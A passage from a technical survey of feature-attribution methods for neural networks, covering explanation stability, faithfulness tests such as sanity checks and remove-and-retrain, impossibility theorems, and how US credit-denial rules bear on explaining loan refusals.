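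The limit can be very loose. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, it is 56 times L. But experiments by Khan and colleagues support the general relationship. They trained the same four-layer network with a strong constraint on L, a weak one and none, and stronger constraints gave more stable explanations.

This result also shows that a kink in the model doesn't affect every explanation. The slope of the lender's unit changes suddenly, but its output doesn't jump. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values for income and debt are (−11.95, 11.95) for the applicant who owes 23.9 and (−12, 12.1) for the one who owes 24.1. The gradient changes completely between the two applicants, but the Shapley values barely change because they divide up an output that is almost the same for both.

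So a smooth model helps, but the most stable method is not always the most faithful. Khan and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on neural networks for four datasets. By their measure, LIME was more stable on all four. They also tested faithfulness in a common way, by altering the features that an explanation ranks highest and measuring the effect on the prediction. On this test, LIME did better than SHAP on one dataset, equally well on another and worse on the remaining two.

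### Which instability counts against the method

Instability caused by sampling noise is always an error in the explanation. If a method gives different scores when it explains the same input to the same model twice, the difference can't come from the model. More samples usually solve this problem. When Agarwal and colleagues compared explanations of test inputs and their close neighbors, the differences shrank toward zero as the number of samples grew, and those for SmoothGrad leveled off at about 200 samples. Narrower neighborhoods needed fewer samples, presumably because the model varies less within them. The formula with σ suggests the reverse because it describes explanations after averaging has removed the noise.

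A method is also at fault if its explanations change more than the quantity they are supposed to describe. For example, tabular LIME's scores can jump at the edge of a bin, and Khan and colleagues point out that this can happen no matter how smooth the model is.

Bins can also make an explanation too stable. Two applicants whose features all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, even if the lender's unit is active for one and inactive for the other. This would improve LIME's score on a stability test.

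The remaining instability comes from the model. If the exact gradient changes from (0, 0) to (−0.4, 1), the network responds differently to the next dollar of debt. The person writing the explanation should then state the range over which each set of slopes applies, or report the effect of a larger change and say how large that change is. A developer who finds the behavior unacceptable can retrain the network. If the developer smoothed only the explanation, the lender would still treat the two applicants differently but give them nearly the same explanation.

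## How faithfulness is tested and what the tests found

People want explanations of neural networks because they don't know how the networks reach their answers, so they usually have no correct explanation to compare a method's scores with. Every test of faithfulness therefore uses a stand-in for the correct explanation, and what the test can show depends on how good the stand-in is.

### Destroying what the network learned

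If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the saliency maps at each step with the original. They also shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

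Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM scores regions of an image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, which gives crisp, attractive outlines. These outlines stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model.

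For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the sizes of the scores stayed similar, and the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. This happens because both methods multiply by the input, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. For a white digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one will both produce a map shaped like the digit.

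An earlier version of the study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), drew the broader conclusion that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly raised concerns about this version, and Adebayo and colleagues say the later paper addresses them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes what the test shows, because the result depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients. Their maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps. When a picture has only one object, there may be little else to highlight, so similar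 maps are weaker evidence against a method.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either. Suppose a method reported the right coefficients for the lender's linear model but swapped those for income and debt. Its scores would still change completely when the weights were randomized, so it would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on its own image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomization, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

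### Deleting features

A more direct test replaces the highest-ranked features with a baseline and measures how much the output changes. If the explanation is good, the output should change a lot, but only a little when the test replaces all the other features instead.

Researchers don't agree on what to put in place of the deleted features, and the choice can hide a feature that matters. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, trained a logistic regression on artificial data generated from 2·x0 − x1. The model classified 98% of test cases correctly and used both features. But when they replaced one feature at a time with its average, the test gave x1 no importance for most data points. A feature already close to its average scores near zero, because replacing it changes almost nothing.

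Interactions between features can also make deletion tests misleading. If a lender approves anyone who has savings or a guarantor, an applicant with both will still get the loan when either one is deleted. Deleting one feature at a time would make it seem that neither matters.

The more common complaint is that deleting parts of an image makes it unlike the training data, so its score may fall for that reason alone.

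### Deleting features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers rank the pixels of every image with the method they are testing, replace the top-ranked fraction with a constant, and train a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried useful information. In a check on artificial data, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed and the removals reached the informative ones.

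The test takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, training three networks for each combination, 120 in all. This was feasible for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet. Integrated Gradients did poorly, although it satisfies completeness. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an even worse result on CIFAR-10. Researchers could remove 70% of the pixels, starting with those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, before the retrained network's accuracy fell. Guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, had the same result. GradCAM was among the best methods in both studies.

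ROAR favors some methods for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, which makes these poor results less conclusive than they look. Neighboring pixels carry much the same information, and the 2018 paper notes that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone. ROAR removes scattered pixels when a map is noisy, leaving their neighbors in place, but removes whole patches when a map is smooth. The 2021 study suggests that smoothness may have helped GradCAM. Smoothing the maps from the study's own method raised that method's performance to about GradCAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and in a related benchmark called ROAD.

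Retraining can also let the new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a map perfectly outlines a handwritten 3, deleting those pixels leaves a hole shaped like a 3, and the new network may learn to identify the digit from the shape of the hole.

The most basic objection to ROAR is that it measures retrained networks instead of the one being explained. Suppose a lender's network uses one record of an applicant's savings and ignores a second, identical record. A correct explanation gives all the credit to the first. If we delete the first record and retrain, the new network will use the second and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation will fail the test. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, which is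 useful to know but different from whether the method is faithful to the original network.

### Explaining models with known answers

Some models are simple enough that researchers can work out the right score for each feature. In a linear regression, each feature contributes its coefficient times its value. A logistic regression outputs a probability, but its log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities) are a sum of the same kind. The log odds of a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent within each class, are also a sum with one term per feature.

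Rahnama and colleagues used these contributions to test LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance on 20 regression datasets and 20 classification datasets. Local permutation importance replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the known contributions, where 1 means both rank the features in the same order.

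| Model | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP pass this check for linear regression but often fail it for the two classifiers. If a method can't explain a logistic regression, there is little reason to trust its explanations of a neural network.

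But nonlinearity can't have caused the drop between the first two rows, because the methods were explaining log odds, which are just as linear as the output of a linear regression. Part of the drop probably comes from the baseline. The known contributions are measured from zero, while SHAP measures from the average. Rahnama and colleagues rescaled the numerical features to average zero, which makes the two agree for those features, but they coded categories as ones and zeros. Suppose 10% of people belong to a category with a coefficient of w. For someone outside it, the known contribution is 0 and the SHAP score is −0.1·w. Both are correct, but the study counts the difference as an error.

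This fits the finding that all three methods did worse on classification datasets with more categorical features. It can't be the full explanation, because SHAP's correlation was only 0.22 on a spam dataset with no categorical features. The implementation must also matter, because local permutation importance should give scores of the same size as SHAP's for a linear model, yet the first row shows 0.677 for one and 0.920 for the other.

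Even when the correct explanation is known, the ranking of methods can depend on how researchers measure closeness to it. For logistic regression, LIME came first by rank correlation, local permutation importance by cosine similarity, and SHAP by Euclidean distance. Rahnama and colleagues also found that the explanations closest to the correct one did not necessarily do best in tests that delete features.

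### Known answers with interactions

None of those models has interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, included them by generating 2,000 random formulas, such as

x1 + e^x4 + log(x1·x4) + x4/x1

The researchers used the terms of the formula as the known answer. A method that gives one score per feature can't match a term containing two features, so they grouped the terms and scores that share features and compared the totals for each group. They also trained models on real data with the same kind of structure.

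Every method's explanations moved further from the known answer as the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction grew. LIME appeared to improve with more features only because it failed to produce any explanation for 61% of the formulas and succeeded on the simpler ones. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, a shorter account of the same study, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) point out that ordinary neural networks contain more interactions than these models, so there is no reason to expect the methods to explain those networks better.

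The table shows some of the results on real data. The figures are cosine distances, where 0 means the scores point in the same direction as the known contributions and 1 means they are at right angles to them.

| Data and model | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAP with conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, smooth curves | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| House prices, small networks added together | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
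| Credit applications, small networks added together | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because they follow largely from how SHAP is defined. When a model is a sum of separate groups of features, SHAP's scores within each group add up to that group's contribution measured from its average, apart from sampling error. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing, so the totals should match. Their test also doesn't measure how a method divides an interaction. For the worker's pay, x1 + x1·x2, hours and the bonus would fall into one group, so (8, 0), (2, 6) and (5, 3) would all get perfect scores because each adds up to 8.

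In the network that predicted house prices, one feature was based on the share of Black residents in each town. SHAP recovered this feature's effect fairly well, but MAPLE failed to detect it. Carmichael and Scheirer stress that their test can expose a poor method but can't prove that a method is faithful for every model.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested methods that report interactions. They trained small networks to recognize strings that follow a rule, until the networks made no mistakes on the training or test data. For one rule, the first two symbols had to be identical and the rest didn't matter, so the interaction between those two symbols should be the strongest. A network that makes no mistakes has very probably learned the rule, but this is inferred from its behavior.

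The table shows how highly each method ranked the correct interaction, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. Group ablation removes two symbols at once and measures the change in the output. Archipelago, a method by Tsang and others, keeps only a group of symbols and measures the resulting output.

| Method | Baselines drawn from valid strings | Baselines drawn from invalid strings | Baseline of zeros |
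|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Group ablation | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Archipelago | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Every method in the table scored perfectly with some baseline and imperfectly with another. The same happened with strings of nested brackets, where the Shapley interaction index scored 0.555 with a baseline of zeros and a perfect 1.000 when the baseline replaced each missing bracket with one of the other type. Nobody would know to use the second baseline without already knowing the rule.

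Jumelet and Zuidema then tested RoBERTa, a much larger language model, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They checked whether words interacted most with the words they depend on in a standard grammatical analysis. This time a baseline of zeros was among the best, scoring 0.746 with the Shapley interaction index. Nobody knows whether RoBERTa uses that grammatical structure, so a low score could mean either that the method failed or that the model doesn't use the structure. Jumelet and Zuidema regard moving from small models with known answers to large models without them as a key open problem.

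### Finding a flaw nobody suspects

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a network and see whether explanations reveal it, as in the husky experiment with snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that the network would learn to use it as a shortcut. They counted a network as flawed only if adding the same tag, pattern or blur to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

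When an X-ray of a hand contained the tag, the maps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was about 0.66 for gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.81 for guided backpropagation, on a scale where 1 means identical. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal networks, which ignored it. There the similarity was between 0.46 and 0.61, again highest for guided backpropagation. This makes sense if guided backpropagation mostly draws edges, since a tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

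Someone who doesn't suspect that the network uses the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where a map can't highlight it. The map may still be faithful, because the network has to use something else for that image. In this case, explanations of a few ordinary inputs don't show how the network generally works.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among participants who had not been warned about spurious signals, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants who had been warned, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad and fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

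The students in the husky experiment had an easier task, because the snow was plainly visible in the photographs.

### Three metrics that reverse each other's rankings

Most networks have no known answer or planted flaw to check an explanation against, so researchers instead use metrics that compare the explanation with the model's outputs on altered inputs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

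Let s(x) be the model's score for the class it predicted, φ a list of scores for the features, and R a set of features that an explanation selects as important.

- **Infidelity** is the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over a chosen set of changes I. It compares the change that the scores predict with the change that occurs. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is s(x) − s(only R kept). It measures how much of the score is lost when everything outside R is removed. Lower is better.
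- **Comprehensiveness** is s(x) − s(R removed). It measures how much is lost when R itself is removed. Higher is better.

The proof uses a model with four features, each present or absent. The input has all four. These are the outputs that matter:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
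| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |

Shanklin and colleagues compare three explanations, A, B and C. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, R contains the two features with the highest scores. For infidelity, each change removes one feature.

| Explanation | Scores | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
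| B | (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 12, from 20 to 8, and removing each of the others on its own lowers it by 3, 2 and 1. Explanation A lists these losses, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of 1, so A has the worst sufficiency. B has the best sufficiency because features 2 and 3 alone produce an output of 7. C has the best comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output to 1.

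Each metric ranks a different explanation first. For example, A scores better than B on infidelity but worse on sufficiency. No metric is wrong, since each measures a different property of the same nine outputs.

The cause is interaction between features. Removing feature 3 lowers the score by 2 points and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. In an additive model, the loss from removing several features is the sum of their separate losses, so the loss from removing a set R and the loss from keeping only R add up to a fixed total. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness would then always rank sets of features in the same order. The list of separate losses, which has zero infidelity, would also identify the best set by both measures.

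Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric partly determines which explanation counts as more faithful.

### When the methods disagree

Explanation methods also disagree with each other in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all said that the sizes of feature scores can't be compared across methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

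Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. We can apply them to explanations A and B above. For measures that need a cutoff, we look at the top two features.

| Measure | What it counts | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both lists contain | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same sign | 0.5 |
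| Signed rank agreement | Shared top features with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole ranking, from −1 to 1 | 0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both lists put in the same order | 0.67 |

They then compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse with more features, and at least as bad for neural networks as for logistic regression. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

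Some of the disagreement on tabular data arises because some methods give slopes and others multiply the slopes by the input. Gradients and SmoothGrad, which give slopes, agreed closely with each other, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which multiply by the input. The two pairs disagreed with each other, and their scores differ even for the lender's linear model.

The choice of features also matters. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches. For Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

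Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions to 13 academics and 12 people from industry. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They varied a lot in which explanation they trusted, but chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know how to resolve the disagreement.

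*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them, with a setting that controls how much they agree. This would spare users some confusion and might produce networks that are easier to explain. But agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness when the methods are similar. Gradients and SmoothGrad, for example, agree mainly because they compute nearly the same thing.

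## Whether one explanation can answer every question

The axioms behind SHAP and Integrated Gradients refer to the model, the input and the baseline, but not to what the reader wants to know. People use the same scores for many purposes. A bank may use them to tell an applicant what to change, and a hospital may use them to check whether a classifier relies on a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers studying cancer drug trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on the trials' results.

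Bilodeau and colleagues think users should first define the question and then look for a method that answers it. Han and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about neighborhoods from their no-free-lunch theorem. The best argument for a general-purpose explanation is that its author often can't know how readers will use it. A fixed method also gives a company less room to pick whichever explanation suits it.

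### Two models with the same score

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns how a model's output changes when one feature moves a limited distance from its current value, such as whether raising the feature would raise the output. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

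Suppose x is an applicant's savings in thousands of dollars, and two lenders turn it into points with these small networks:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1)

g(x) = 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

| Savings | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| g | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

For an applicant with savings of 2 and a baseline of 0, both models' outputs rise from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives savings a score of 1 in both. But another $500 in savings would raise the first model's output by half a point and lower the second's by the same amount. If each model also adds points for other features, a complete method that is also linear still gives savings the same score in both.

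The general construction keeps the function unchanged near the input and attaches a straight line further away, with a slope chosen to give any desired score. For instance, we could keep f as it is above 1 but let the output fall from 5 to 0 as savings rise from 0 to 1. The score at 2 would then be 1 − 5 = −4, although more savings would still help. If the baseline is a distribution of inputs, the same construction works by changing the average output. Any score is therefore compatible with any behavior near the input, provided that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighborhood and the model can represent a bent line of this kind, as ReLU networks can.

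Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. A user sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Specificity is the probability of correctly answering "rises", taking the worst case over all the models that rise. Sensitivity is the same for "falls". For any way of using the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

To prove this, suppose a user who sees a score of 1 answers "falls" with probability t. She is right about g with probability t and about f with probability 1 − t, so her worst-case probabilities of being right in the two cases add up to at most 1. A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin is right with probability ½ in each case, so those probabilities also add up to 1.

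The theorem applies only to complete methods, so it doesn't cover gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient reveals whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change, although their proof chooses "small enough" separately for each model. Scores from complete methods still carry some information, since their sum gives the exact difference between the output and the baseline output.

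### Worst cases and typical cases

Bilodeau and colleagues present an average-case result and experiments to answer the objection that f and g are contrived and that attributions may work well for the networks people actually train.

The average-case result uses simple models, such as a·x² − x with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Suppose we explain the output at x = 1 using baseline inputs that average 0 and whose squares average 0.75. The score is then 0.25a − 1, which is positive when a is above 4. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The score and the slope therefore have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a family of such models, the score gives the wrong sign for the slope at least a quarter of the time.

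The experiments tested whether each method could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether it could find the features to which the output was most sensitive. They used ten networks trained on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and 20 test inputs per network. Moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range gave the correct answers. On almost every dataset, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on both tasks. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but they often failed too. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

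Part of this result arises because the experiment took a high score for a feature to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. That rule fails even for the lender's linear model. Someone with an income of 40, which is 10 below average, gets a score of −5 for income, but earning more would still raise her total. Dividing −5 by −10 gives the correct coefficient, 0.5. The same problem probably explains why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with each feature's average as the baseline than with its minimum. No value lies below the minimum, so with that baseline the sign of the score depends only on the slopes.

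The experiment is still a fair test, because applied researchers commonly read scores this way. Dividing by the distance from the baseline doesn't help with f and g, because it gives ½ for both.

### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model on more inputs. One extra run with savings set to 2.5 is enough to distinguish f from g.

Establishing that a feature has no effect anywhere in a range takes more runs, but it is also possible if the output can't change faster than some known rate. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit, and we want to detect a change of 0.1 anywhere in a range one unit wide. To change by 0.1, the output must differ from its starting value over a stretch at least 0.1 wide. Each random query therefore has at least a 10% chance of finding a difference, and 44 queries will all miss it less than 1% of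 the time. The test has no false positives, because any difference it finds is real.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting it. A developer can run the model that many times, but an applicant with a letter from the bank can't run it at all, so the bank has to decide in advance which question the letter will answer.

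### Slopes and shares in one list

An earlier theorem shows why a single list of scores can't give both slopes and shares of the output. It comes from *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, by Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret, and applies to functions made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. A method has "weak dependence" on the input if all inputs in the same linear region get the same scores, as they do with gradients. A method is complete if the output can be worked out from the input and its scores, which is a broader definition than usual. If the method uses a baseline, the baseline's scores are also available, and it must be possible to work out the difference in outputs. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no method has both properties for all such functions.

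The proof works by counting. With D features, a linear region has D coefficients plus a constant, so D scores are too few to record everything that determines the output. Two different functions must therefore share a list of scores. (Strictly, one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, so the argument also needs scores that vary continuously with the coefficients.)

Their example is a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when neither feature is above 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. All three inputs below are in the second region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2.

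| Input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients, from a baseline of zero |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

Integrated Gradients ranks x2 first, then ties the two features, then ranks x1 first, which Srinivas and Fleuret call counterintuitive. These rankings correctly describe how the output built up from zero, but they are a poor guide to how it will change next.

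The conflict disappears for linear models, for networks without constants, and when the input and baseline lie in the same region. For other cases, Srinivas and Fleuret propose full-gradients, a longer list of scores that covers the network's constants as well as its features. For the unit max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1), the scores are 1 for each feature and −1 for the constant. The features' scores match the slopes, and all three scores sum to the output, because the −1 is assigned to the constant instead of being divided between the features. But a trained network has a constant for almost every neuron, so for images Srinivas and Fleuret combine the scores into one approximate map.

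### How far the theorems reach

Restricting the model helps only if it rules out pairs like f and g. Requiring a linear model does this, but requiring an additive one doesn't, because f and g have only one feature each and so are already additive. Additive models are still easier to explain, since a reader can see from the curve for savings which way it slopes at 2. Requiring that the output never fall as savings rise would exclude g and settle the direction of any effect, but not whether extra savings would raise the score at all when savings are 2. Both min(x, 1) and x/2 equal 1 at that point, but only x/2 is still rising.

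A more modest defense is that attributions suggest what to test. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues saw identical scores for differently bonded atoms, which led them to a flaw they could confirm in the network's design. We find this defense convincing for developers, but it doesn't help people who receive the scores and can't test anything.

Recent work has mostly found further limits. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so another method of this kind is unlikely to answer questions that the existing ones can't. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, because equally good models can rank such features differently. The paper proposes averaging attributions over many models,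 which gives correlated features equal credit instead of ranking them. The average is useful for studying the data, but not for explaining the particular model used to refuse an applicant.

### Faithful to what claim

If different questions need different scores, "Is this explanation faithful?" may also have no single answer. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation describes the model accurately, but a list of scores can be interpreted in different ways. It could be a prediction of how much the output would fall without each feature, or a claim that the top two features are enough to produce the output.

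Turning the requirement into a measurement means choosing which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues describe eight existing metrics in terms of these three choices. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for example, differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original.

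Shanklin and colleagues consider two other explanations for the disagreement between metrics. They reject the idea that researchers disagree about what faithfulness is, because all eight metrics test a claim against the model's outputs. They also reject the idea that researchers are measuring the same quantity with different amounts of error, because each metric defines a different quantity, so better measurement wouldn't make the metrics agree.

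That last step is less secure, because their framework allows only metrics that compare outputs. It leaves out researchers who think an explanation must follow the internal computation, and they do seem to have a different idea of faithfulness. For attributions that describe a model's outputs, however, we think the argument is right, and a developer can't justify a metric without saying what the scores are for.

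### The reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues test their argument on credit denials, where the law offers some guidance on what an explanation is for. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, requires American lenders to give the principal reasons when they refuse someone credit. Congress wanted this requirement to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances.

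The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and not to leave out a principal reason. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

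Lenders don't have to use any one method to choose the reasons, but the CFPB gives two examples. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. For the lender's linear model, the second method measures each factor's contribution from the average, so the notice would name debt. Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, which is true of an additive model but not of a neural network with interactions.

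In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew this circular and a later one about the notices on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The US Small Business Administration's advocacy office says in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* that the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

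A rule that took effect in July 2026 kept this duty but changed other parts of Regulation B. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removed the test for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special-purpose credit programs. Shanklin and colleagues point out that lenders must still notify applicants and may not deliberately treat protected groups differently.

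### The Wells Fargo procedure

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo propose a way to find the reasons for a refusal when a model has interactions. They compare the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. They divide the difference in the log odds of default among the features with Shapley values, using the reference applicant as the baseline. The largest contributions become the reasons. They consider the exact calculation practical for up to about 20 features.

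They demonstrated the procedure on a neural network trained on simulated credit card data with ten features. Several features measured nearly the same thing, so they combined the features into five groups. The lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 25%. The predicted risk was 29.4% for the first applicant, 85.8% for the second and 1.6% for the reference applicant.

| Group | First applicant | Second applicant |
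|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 (59%) | 1.785 (30%) |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.173 (36%) | 0 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.476 (76%) |
| Balances | 0.126 (4%) | −0.328 (−6%) |
| Share of available credit used | 0.018 (1%) | −0.018 (0%) |

Grouping makes the notice easier to understand. Without it, three of the second applicant's four largest contributions would have been about late payments. But grouping also changes the contributions, even for credit history, which is a group by itself. Its contribution for this applicant changed from 1.565 when the other features were combined. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large contribution from a group doesn't show which item to name. A problem with revolving credit could mean a high balance, heavy use of the available credit or a low limit. The paper also notes that contributions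 can add up exactly even if the reference applicant is a poor choice.

Nair and colleagues also required the predicted risk to move in the expected direction for six of the ten features. This matters because a notice can name a factor without indicating whether a higher or lower value would have helped. An applicant who reads "number of inquiries" will assume that fewer would have been better, and the constraint ensures that this assumption is correct.

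### What the law supports and what it leaves open

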